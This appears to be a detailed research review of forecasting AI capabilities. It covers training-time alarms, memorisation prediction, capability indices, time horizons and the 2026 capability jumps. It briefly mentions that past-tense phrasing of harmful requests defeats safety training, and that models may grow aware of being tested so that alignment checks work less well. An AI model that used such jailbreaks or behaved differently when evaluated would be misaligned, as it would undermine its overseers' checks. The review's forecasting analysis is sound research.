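The biggest obstacle is that researchers don't know the precursors of most abilities that worry developers. An induction head has a short, well-understood circuit, but finding flaws in software probably depends on many mechanisms, some of which may also be useful for harmless tasks. An alarm based on any one of them could fail the way the previous-token head did in the trap language.

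A frontier developer also has only one full-scale run. Howe used 15 runs to calculate the forecast intervals, and the method requires at least nine for 90% coverage. A developer could estimate the ratio from small models and apply it to a large one, but nobody knows whether it would still hold. In the blind tests, Howe changed the network size only by increasing the width from 256 to 320.

False alarms are even harder to measure, because a developer would need large models that lack the ability. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, an alarm would have to stay silent in 59 blocked runs. How low the rate needs to be depends on the consequences of a mistake. Barez and colleagues describe earlier work on predicting which training text a model will memorise, in which the researchers preferred false alarms to misses. A false alarm wasted only a cheap trial run, while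 a miss meant training a full model that could leak the text. During a frontier run, a false alarm could mean pausing very expensive training for no reason.

Howe considers a library of blocked runs the most practical next step. Developers could create these runs by removing the training text an ability depends on. Barez and colleagues describe a project that trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out text about biological hazards, and the models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. The filtering was meant to make models safer, but researchers could also use such models to check whether a proposed alarm goes off when the ability is missing.

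Developers would also have to recalibrate an alarm whenever a new recipe changed the speed of learning. Even if the ratio carried over perfectly, the warning might come late. If an ability appeared on day 100 of a training run, a warning 84% of the way there would come on day 84, leaving the developer 16 days to decide whether to pause the run. The developer would need to have prepared any tests for the ability beforehand.

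## What does access to training add when both approaches face the same question?

So far, access to a training run has helped forecasters mainly by giving them the run's own early scores and losses. In a forecast for a model with 535 billion parameters, measurements from the first 4% of training cut the error in predicted loss by almost three quarters. Researchers have rarely tested measurements from inside a network against measurements of its outputs on the same question. When Howe compared them for induction heads in the trap language, the most reliable alarm combined the two kinds of measurement.

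### Predicting what a model will memorise

Language models memorise some passages of their training text, which is a problem if a passage contains someone's private details. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) asked whether a developer could predict, using little compute, which passages a large model would memorise. They compared predictions from smaller models that had finished training with predictions from early checkpoints of the large model itself.

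The study used the Pythia models, the largest of which has 12 billion parameters, because every model in the family read the same text in the same order. A passage counted as memorised if a model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. Precision is the share of the predictor's memorised passages that the finished 12-billion-parameter model also memorised. Recall is the share of the finished model's memorised passages that the predictor had memorised.

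Recall matters more to the developer, because missing a memorised passage is worse than raising a false alarm. If the finished model memorises 100 private passages and the predictor's recall is 0.5, the developer gets no warning about 50 of them.

The table pairs predictors that used similar amounts of compute, estimated from model size and progress through training.

| Predictor | Share of the full run's compute | Precision | Recall |
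|---|---|---|---|
| Finished 1.4-billion model | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 12-billion checkpoint | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| Finished 2.8-billion model | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| 12-billion checkpoint | 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 |
| Finished 6.9-billion model | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12-billion checkpoint | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |

The checkpoint figures cover only passages from the first 16% of training, so the pairs are not perfectly matched. But Biderman and colleagues also compared predictors at equal compute and found a similar result. Above about 10% of the full budget, the smallest model trained with that much compute was the best predictor. Between 1% and 10%, model size made no difference. Larger models did better only below 1%, where recall was poor.

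An early draft of the paper reached the opposite conclusion. It gave the earliest checkpoint a recall of 0.918 and a precision of 0.500. The team then found an error in its analysis code, and the corrected paper gives a recall of 0.500 and a precision of 0.918. The corrected results don't support the claim that checkpoints predict memorisation better than smaller finished models, though Biderman and colleagues repeat it in their 2026 position paper.

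Checkpoints may have done worse because of when memorisation happens. The position paper cites evidence that memorisation rises sharply at the end of training, which an earlier checkpoint cannot show. Still, a comparison at equal compute is mainly useful to a developer choosing a trial run before the full one. Once the full run is under way, its checkpoints can be tested without any extra training.

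Researchers also can't test whether a checkpoint has memorised a passage until the model has been trained on it. The 2023 paper therefore suggests putting sensitive text near the start of training, relying on an earlier finding that where text appears in training doesn't affect memorisation. According to the position paper, later studies with better methods found that models are more likely to memorise text that appears later in training. Testing text that has been moved to the start could therefore underestimate the risk that the model would memorise it in its original place.

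Even the 6.9-billion-parameter model missed about a fifth of what the 12-billion-parameter model memorised. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) trained a transformer to predict memorisation from the context. It found that memorised text, the kind a developer worries about, was harder to predict than unmemorised text. Both predictors in the 2023 study tested only the models' outputs, so the internals of an early checkpoint might have given a better warning.

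### Forecasting from the start of a run

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to forecast test scores from the first fifth of a training run. It takes in:

- the model's accuracy on the task at each test so far;
- the amount of compute between tests;
- the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 separate tokens of ordinary text.

The researchers trained this forecaster on 144 public runs, covering models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 66 tasks. They tested it on runs with new seeds, training text and architectures, including Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves that convert average loss into accuracy.

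The researchers gave the S-curves one advantage, the run's true future loss, but each curve was based on earlier runs and did not use the new run's own scores. Those scores mattered most, since a version of the forecaster that used only past accuracy and compute achieved about 90% of the improvement. Token probabilities added the other 10%, roughly 0.16 points, and average loss added nothing.

Averaging loses some useful information, because two models can have the same average loss even if one has improved on common words and the other on rare ones. But token probabilities are outputs too, so none of the forecaster's advantage came from looking at weights or circuits. Most of that advantage requires only a series of test scores from the same run.

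The low average error is also weaker evidence about jumps than it seems. On the ten main tasks, always predicting the average score from earlier runs would miss by only 2.4 to 8.8 points, so there was limited room for large errors. Missing a jump by 50 points on one of the 66 tasks would raise the forecaster's average error by less than a point. The study covers only classification tasks, where the model chooses among given answers.

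The forecaster is more useful than the S-curves for choosing between runs. It correctly picked which of two runs would finish with the better score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7%. It also gives a range for each forecast, and its 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the true scores.

### One predictor for internals and test scores

In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) used TabPFN, an existing predictor that takes a table of past examples and estimates the missing value for a new one. Each example was a record from a training run, with its settings, progress and a result. They could therefore use the same predictor, without retraining it, for loss, benchmark scores and measurements of the network's internals.

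TabPFN used records from models with up to 530 million parameters to predict the average score of larger models on ten benchmarks. Its error was 1.62 points, compared with 3.40 for XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees. Because both methods used the same records, the result shows that TabPFN was the better predictor but doesn't show whether internal measurements improve forecasts of ability.

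Most of the error came from the largest models. The error was 0.78 points for models with 750 million parameters and 2.46 points for those with 1 billion. The forecasts underestimated the 1-billion models, which in 84% of cases scored higher than any model in the original records. Extrapolating beyond the observed scores was hard with this predictor, as it is with ordinary curves.

Li and Liu predicted two internal quantities, the size of the weights and the size of the gradient, from only the training settings and the stage of training. The gradient is the slope of the loss, which determines each update to the weights. On larger models, the forecasts were typically within a factor of about 1.2 for the weights and 1.3 for the gradient. The forecasts followed the slow rise and fall in the size of the weights but missed individual spikes in the gradient.

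A loss spike can depend on what happens in one particular run, so a forecast based on the training recipe will probably miss it, and a developer who wants to catch it has to monitor the run itself. Such spikes can matter, as the only two outliers among the repeated Pythia runs were models whose loss had spiked during training.

Li and Liu also tested how much a run's early data helps, using a model that was still in training. The model was Marin's, with 535 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token. On 25 August 2026, they fixed a forecast of its loss based on four smaller runs and five measurements from the first 3.84% of the large run. The next 14 measurements gave these errors:

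| Forecast | Data from the large run | Average error in loss |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | First 3.84% | 0.0216 |
| Marin's scaling law | None | 0.0576 |
| TabPFN | None | 0.0788 |

Without the early measurements, TabPFN did worse than the scaling law, so its advantage came from having seen the start of the run. This is good evidence that training records are useful, but the forecast was short, since the last of the 14 measurements came at 14.6% of training. Li and Liu also settled the scoring rules after the first two measurements had arrived. The benefit varied across seven earlier Marin runs, where adding the first 20% of the loss record reduced the average error by 56% but improved the forecast for only four.

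### Reading an answer before the model gives it

Internal measurements are most useful when they contain information that outputs lack. Barez and colleagues describe a case in finetuning where internal features sometimes showed that a model was becoming misaligned before behavioural tests did. Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, looked for a similar early sign of reasoning ability.

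Lam-Muir trained a model with 30 million parameters that applies the same four layers repeatedly before answering. The questions were about an artificial world of entities and relations. A two-hop question follows two relations, as in "Who is the teacher of Ann's sister?", and a three-hop question follows three. One model received the questions as symbols and another as English-like sentences. Training moved on to longer questions once the model answered more than 95% of new questions correctly.

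The symbolic model took 70 epochs to master three-hop questions, and the verbal model took 13,055. The verbal model then needed only eight more epochs to master four-hop questions. During the three-hop stage, it had never answered more than three of the 40 four-hop test questions correctly, and at the end of that stage it answered none correctly. Anyone extrapolating from those scores would have had no warning of the jump.

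To test whether the model contained more information than its answers showed, Lam-Muir used a probe, a simple classifier for reading information from a model's internal activity. The probe had to identify the correct answer from 40 possibilities for questions that the model did not yet answer correctly.

| Method | Verbal model | Symbolic model |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing evenly | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Using only how common each answer is | 4.8% | 4.6% |
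| Probe on an untrained network | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| Probe on the trained network | 5.6% | 10.2% |

The symbolic result is fairly convincing, since the probe's accuracy was more than twice that of either control. The verbal result is weak, since the probe scored less than a point above the baseline of guessing the most common answers. In both models, the probe was never correct for many of the 40 answers. A probe can also read information that the network never uses, so the results don't show that the model had worked out the answer.

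Lam-Muir concluded that this experiment could not show whether the probe's accuracy rises over training and warns of the jump, which a forecaster would want to know. The probe applies only to questions the model still gets wrong, and questions leave that group as the model learns them.

Suppose, for example, that the probe reads the answers to 50 easy questions with 20% accuracy and to 50 hard ones with 4%, for an average of 12%. The model then learns the easy questions, so they leave the group. Even if the probe's accuracy on the hard questions rises to 6%, the average falls to 6%. The curve would show a decline although the internal signal had become stronger on the remaining questions.

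Lam-Muir could not follow the same questions throughout because too few remained eligible. Only about 55% of the eligible questions stayed eligible from one checkpoint to the next, and no pair of neighbouring checkpoints shared at least two questions for each of the 40 answers, the minimum set in advance. Lam-Muir therefore never ran the probe across the checkpoints and reported that this design could not answer the question, so the result is not evidence against internal development.

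This limit applies to one way of choosing test questions, not to every internal measurement. Nanda and colleagues, for example, could follow the same pairs of numbers throughout training. Even with a fixed set of questions, though, a rising probe score would not show that the model uses the information. To show that it does, researchers have to change the internal state and check whether the answer changes as predicted. Lam-Muir proposes this as the next step.

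Forecasters can track a model's weights without choosing test questions. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) used public Pythia checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps, to test whether recent changes in the weights predict changes over the next 5,000 steps. Changes in small groups of parameters, such as biases, were the most predictable. The large matrices that do most of the network's computation were largely unpredictable as a whole, though they contained small predictable regions that shifted during training. Forecasters are therefore unlikely to be able to extrapolate the weights far into the future and test the resulting model before it exists.

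### Does a forecast need an explanation?

In their position paper, Biderman and colleagues argue that a science of AI has to study how training produces a model's behaviour. They set out three goals, each harder than the last:

1. Predict a property of a model before its training ends, and ideally before it begins.
2. Intervene when a run is heading towards a bad result.
3. Design a training procedure that reliably produces chosen properties.

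They object that developers usually repair finished models instead, and that the repairs break easily. Safety training can fail after someone finetunes the model on harmless data, or when a user phrases a harmful request in the past tense. Developers are still far from being able to design even simple properties into a model. For example, a developer might want an image generator to show women in each profession in the same proportion as in US labour statistics. No known training method achieves this, including matching that proportion in the training images.

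One view opposed to the position paper is that experiments, benchmarks and repairs are enough as long as models keep improving. Another is that neural networks are too complicated for a useful theory. Forecasting raises a further difficulty, because a curve fitted to past runs can be accurate even if nobody knows why. The position paper accepts this and treats successful prediction as necessary but not sufficient for scientific understanding.

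Hu and colleagues trained their forecaster only on transformers, but it also worked on a model that mixes attention with recurrent layers. They don't yet know which patterns it uses to make its predictions, but that may not matter for choosing between two training runs.

Access to training matters more when the recipe changes. When Howe intervened in grokking runs, the monitor fitted to ordinary runs failed, but the one based on knowledge of the mechanism still worked. Li and Liu's error in predicting loss curves rose nearly eightfold when they withheld the name of the training-data recipe. Every recipe in that test had already appeared in the records, so the predictor didn't have to work out the effect of a new one.

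These results are a good reason to study mechanisms, but they don't show that a general theory of training would forecast better. The position paper describes memorisation as one of the more successful areas of research on training, yet it still lists predicting which passages a model will memorise as an open problem.

### What each level of access allows

In their memorisation study, Biderman and colleagues assumed that the forecaster was the model's developer, who had full access to the content and order of the training text and could save checkpoints at any time. Most outsiders have only an API, which lets them send questions to a model and receive its answers. They can ask the model to explain an answer, but Barez and colleagues warn that a plausible explanation may not reflect how the model reached it.

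In the table, each level includes the tests available at the levels above it.

| Access | What a forecaster can test | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| API only | Test scores, rare successes found by repeated sampling, and the model's explanations of its answers | Internal structures, and usually loss on chosen text unless the developer publishes it |
| Final weights | Loss on individual tokens, abilities that finetuning brings out, internal structures, and the effects of removing them | When a structure formed, and how much warning it would have given |
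| Weights and saved checkpoints | Whether a structure formed before an ability, how scores changed during training, and how the weights moved | Events between checkpoints, and which text the model had read by each one |
| Full training records, including data order, settings and logs | Memorisation of particular passages, links between training text and abilities, and forecasts updated during the run | False-alarm rates and the causes of a jump, which usually require new training runs |

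## What did test scores and pretraining loss each show about the frontier models of 2026?

Test scores and pretraining loss each showed a sudden improvement in 2026, but in different companies' models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, scored about five months ahead of the company's earlier trend. From February, OpenAI's models improved about seven times faster than before at predicting text, yet two capabilities indices show no break then. People outside the companies got no advance warning from either measure, because test scores became available only once there was a model to test, and the companies published their loss figures in November and December.

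### How a capabilities index works

A capabilities index puts old and new tests on one scale by linking them through the models that have taken both. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the procedure for an index of mathematical ability:

1. Collect each model's results on individual questions from several tests of different difficulty.
2. Give each model an ability, θ. Give each question a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones.
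3. Assume that a model answers a question correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).
4. Adjust all these numbers together until the probabilities match the results as closely as possible, with a penalty for extreme values.
5. Stretch and shift the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

For two questions with a = 1, the formula gives these chances of a correct answer:

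| Model's ability, θ | Easy question (b = 0) | Hard question (b = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 73% | 12% |
| 2 | 88% | 27% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% |

The easy question mostly separates the weaker models from one another, and the hard question mostly separates the stronger ones. If enough models have answered both, the procedure can place a new model on the scale even if that model has answered only hard questions.

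Epoch AI's general index, the ECI (Epoch Capabilities Index), uses the same two reference scores. The other scores are uncertain. For example, Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a score of 152, with an interval from 149 to 157.

### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the earlier trend on Anthropic's own index. That trend rose 13.6 points a year, so the gap equals about five months of progress (5.8 / 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years).

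A gap of 5.8 points is smaller than the full width of Epoch's interval for GPT-5.2, so a single score from a different index might not have revealed it. Scores also depend on which tests an index includes. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that the two indices differ because Anthropic's probably contains more coding and tasks that need many successive actions, while progress in mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch's.

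A general index can also understate a jump in one field. In a June 2026 review of the public evidence, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but found it unclear how much better the model was at discovering them in practice. A developer worried about cyberattacks would need separate forecasts for discovering and exploiting flaws, because the general score doesn't distinguish the two skills.

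The scores of later models raised the question of whether Mythos Preview was a single jump or part of a steeper trend. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, examined Anthropic's progress from inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times.

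dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of the index for the forum LessWrong. METR's faster trend was about 29 points a year. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the data well, and agreed with METR that a jump alone did not. The table shows roughly how the three accounts differ, using a jump of 5.8 points and the old rate of 13.6 points a year.

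| Account | Gain from October 2025 to April 2026 | Gain from October 2025 to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper slope from October 2025 | 14.5 points | 29.0 points |
| Jump in April, then the old slope | 12.6 points | 19.4 points |
| Jump in April, then 1.63 times the old slope | 12.6 points | 23.7 points |

The accounts differ by only two points in April, so nobody could have chosen between them from Mythos Preview's score. The choice also affects the size of the surprise. On a trend of 29 points a year, 5.8 points is less than two and a half months of progress.

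The cause is also in dispute. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, by Mowshowitz's account. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, points out that the rate of improvement in OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. That doubling coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not jump in this way until late 2025. Each company sped up once, at a different time, so the industry did not double its speed twice. Anthropic's jump might therefore be the gain from reasoning models arriving later, in which case a forecaster should expect steady progress at the new rate rather than continued acceleration.

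### Time horizons

METR's own best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it in four steps:

1. Ask people to do a set of software tasks, and average the times of those who succeed. Where nobody succeeds, estimate the time another way.
2. Give the same tasks to the model.
3. Fit an S-curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time.
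4. Read off the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, with a wide interval. Estimates become less certain when a model solves most of the longest tasks, because step 4 then depends on a part of the curve where there are few failures to determine its shape. Suppose the longest tasks take people eight hours and a model solves 90% of them. Its horizon is 24 hours if its odds of success fall by three quarters each time task length doubles, but 72 hours if they fall by half.

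The human times add more uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) recalculated METR's results to account for it. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but individual horizons were much less stable. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%.

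These results support using time horizons to measure the long-term trend more than to detect a jump in one model. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged. But METR might have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

Multiplying the human time for a task by a given factor does not always add the same difficulty for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although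 both are tenfold increases. A model family passing through the 2 to 30 minute range could seem to jump after a modest gain in ability. This would not explain a horizon of 16 hours, which is well above that range.

### Which curve best predicts new scores?

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve on data not used to fit them, from the slowest-growing, a straight line, to the fastest, a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to data from early models, predicted the results for all later ones, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Its main measure of accuracy was the average error over the following six months.

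Epoch AI tested which curves best predicted four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizons, a mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not establish a precise growth rate.

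A single straight line best fit the scores on WeirdML V2, in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch's researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had not focused on this kind of work, but they had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. The acceleration may be limited to fields such as programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reward the model.

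The winning pair of lines could not have been used to predict the first reasoning models. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, so forecasters fitting curves to public scores that spring had no reasoning model from which to draw the second line. Epoch AI estimates that non-reasoning models gain 6 points a year, which would have put o1, released in December 2024, about 3.5 points above GPT-4o, released that May. In Epoch's table of scores, o1 is 14 points above GPT-4o. A forecaster using the old trend would have been wrong by about ten points, nearly twice the gap between Mythos Preview and Anthropic's trend.

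### Does a jump have a definite size?

In *General capability* (August 2026), Lewis objected that none of these scales can measure the size of a jump. Lewis compares the index to IQ, where the statistical model sets the distance between scores, so a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100.

Test data cannot show which spacing between models is right, because the formula for the index fits every result equally well on different scales. Suppose that four successive models have abilities (θ) of 0, 1, 2 and 3, which looks like steady progress. Describing each model by φ = e^θ instead gives 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, which looks like rapid acceleration. The chance of a correct answer is then written as φ^a/(φ^a + e^(ab)), but its value is the same as before.

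Lewis extends the objection to the other measures. Loss resembles reaction time, which does not change in proportion to human intelligence. Time horizons depend on an exponential conversion from the total score on METR's tasks. Agreement between measures may not answer the objection, because researchers choose and design benchmarks with existing models in mind. Lewis thinks a shared flaw in measurement could explain why both the ECI and time horizons accelerated in 2024.

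This is a good reason not to read much into "5.8 points", or into a claim that one jump was twice as large as another. Jumps are still meaningful, because rescaling cannot change which of two models scores higher. If competitors took five months to match a model, its lead was five months on any scale. But when a new model outscores all earlier ones, calling it "five months ahead" depends on extending a trend beyond the data, and the choice of scale affects the shape of that trend. Safety teams can avoid this problem by forecasting a specific outcome, such as whether a model will be able to break into a particular kind of system.

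### OpenAI's loss figures

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published log-perplexity figures for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on the same set of code, which came from its own codebase and had been kept out of training. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives approximate values for two named models and an unnamed one. Log-perplexity is easier to interpret when converted into the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model assigns to the correct token.

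| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Unnamed model | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

These small differences compound over a passage. When loss on code falls from 0.91 to 0.76, the model gives a correct sequence of 100 tokens about three million times as much probability.

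Most of the improvement in pretraining loss since GPT-4 is recent. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The larger GPT-4.5 was an exception, and its loss was similar to that of the much later GPT-5.5.

Cotra and Denain of METR found a sevenfold speed-up by fitting two straight lines to these figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary. The change itself is therefore better established than its exact size.

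### What caused the break?

One possibility is that OpenAI fixed a problem that had held it back. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, the code name for a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied this backlog of improvements to larger training runs in quick succession. gw considers this the leading explanation but does not claim to be certain of it.

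The figures could also exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small, but he doubts that this explains the shape of the curve. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer one produces fewer and longer tokens, each is harder to predict, so uncorrected figures would understate the progress made around 2024. That could make the earlier period look too flat, but it would not create a break in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

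A change in training text is harder to rule out. The test set is all code, so a model trained on more code might predict it better without improving as much at other things. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) mentions the share of code in training as one possible source of gains. Raschka would also like to see the same losses plotted against compute, which would help separate the effects of better methods from those of larger training runs.

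If a backlog caused the recent speed, the pace could slow once OpenAI has used it up. If AI systems are making research permanently faster, the pace could continue or increase. At the rate since February, 0.156 a year, a developer would need about five to six months to go from 0.76 to Pachocki's window of 0.68–0.70. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, it would take between 2.7 and 3.6 years.

Anthropic's figures, published on 4 December, are inconclusive. METR updated its analysis and found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat in earlier years, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies also used different test data, so METR warns against comparing their curves directly.

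### Why didn't the indices show the same break?

If lower loss makes a model more capable, test scores should start rising faster when loss suddenly starts falling faster. METR found no break at the corresponding time in either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses the METR Capability Index to assess public models.

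On 5 December, three METR researchers proposed an explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output, such as by reasoning at length before answering. Both skills raise test scores, but pretraining loss measures only the first. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from longer reasoning in some years and from better prediction in others.

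Suppose better reasoning added nine points to an index one year and better prediction added one, and the next year they added three and seven. The index would rise by ten points both years, while the improvement in loss would speed up sevenfold. METR presents its explanation as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its research reports. Researchers could test the hypothesis by limiting all models to short answers, which should make the break in loss more visible in the scores.

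### What pretraining loss misses

Kaplan's reply to Pachocki makes the opposite point, that scores can jump when loss does not. Large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capabilities but hardly changed pretraining loss, for example in successive Claude Sonnet models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives another example, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but index scores of 127 and 149. The table adds two more comparisons, using Epoch AI's index scores.

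| Earlier model | Later model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o3 | Roughly equal | 127 to 149 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 | Little different | 126 to 152 |
| GPT-4.5 | o3 | Apparently worse in o3 | 137 to 147 |

Someone who tracked only pretraining loss would have missed the rise of reasoning models and expected o3 to be weaker than GPT-4.5. But Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Developers then have to add a separate forecast for reinforcement learning.

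Even before reinforcement learning, equal loss implies equal ability only if the models are trained on the same data, and the 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues carries this condition. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss because the training text varied.

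In runs of 10¹⁹ operations, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These runs were tiny by current standards. But if data matter as much at frontier scale, much of the progress in pretraining comes from better data, which makes loss hard to translate into ability. The loss thresholds that Du and colleagues found for tests such as MMLU would then shift from one generation of models to the next.

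Average loss also doesn't show changes in individual skills. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's chart.

### Limits based on loss

Pachocki wants to use loss to decide when developers should stop and improve their safety methods. Under the proposed "common limits", developers would commit not to cross a level based on perplexity and other measurements until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for going further is a successor to current monitoring of a model's written reasoning. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects present methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well as loss falls, and models to become more aware that they are being trained or tested.

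A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on compute. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of operations, and lower loss reflects those gains in pretraining. But a common limit requires a common measurement, which the published figures do not provide. Suppose that two models read the same 1,000 characters:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 250 | 320 |
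| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Total loss | 200 | 208 |
| Loss per character | 0.200 | 0.208 |

Model B has the lower loss per token but is slightly worse at predicting the text. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters makes the models comparable if both read the same passage. Companies that test their models on different private texts would still have to agree on a shared one and keep it out of everyone's training data.

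Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure. Under such a limit, a developer benefits when its loss looks high. It could choose a tokenizer that produces longer tokens, or train less on text that resembles the test. It could also stop improving pretraining and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Lorica adds another of Anthropic's objections, that developers could use a pause to find better training methods and apply them once it ends. Pachocki's "other measurements" could cover reinforcement learning, but someone would have to specify them.

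### Who had a warning, and when?

Neither measure gave the public advance warning of the changes seen in 2026. METR's time horizons cover public models. Its page, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that results may come some time after a release, and that METR skips some releases entirely. The evidence on other measures also came late:

| Change | When it happened | When the evidence became public |
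|---|---|---|
| Faster progress at Anthropic | From about October 2025 | METR's assessment, 5 November 2026 |
| Faster fall in OpenAI's loss | From about February 2026 | OpenAI's figures, 22 November 2026 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Anthropic's loss curve, 4 December 2026 |

nostalgebraist argues that the change at Anthropic is also visible in Epoch's public index, so outsiders did not have to wait for METR's report. They did have to wait for Anthropic to release enough models to reveal a new slope.

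The companies had much more information. OpenAI had each model's loss before reinforcement learning and release, so it could have known that its pretraining was improving unusually fast before customers used the models. The published figures show that the companies had this early data, but none is a dated forecast of what GPT-5.3 or Mythos Preview would be able to do, so they don't show whether anyone used the data to predict a particular ability.

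METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence METR saw had several plausible explanations, and that both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers could not check much of the reasoning.

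OpenAI's next model may be the first that the public has some advance notice of. The November chart includes an internal model that performs better than GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest released model on the chart. Anyone preparing for the internal model's release, or for a later model in the 0.68–0.70 window, knows that pretraining has improved again but not how much reinforcement learning will add. Even Pachocki cannot tell them which new abilities to test for.
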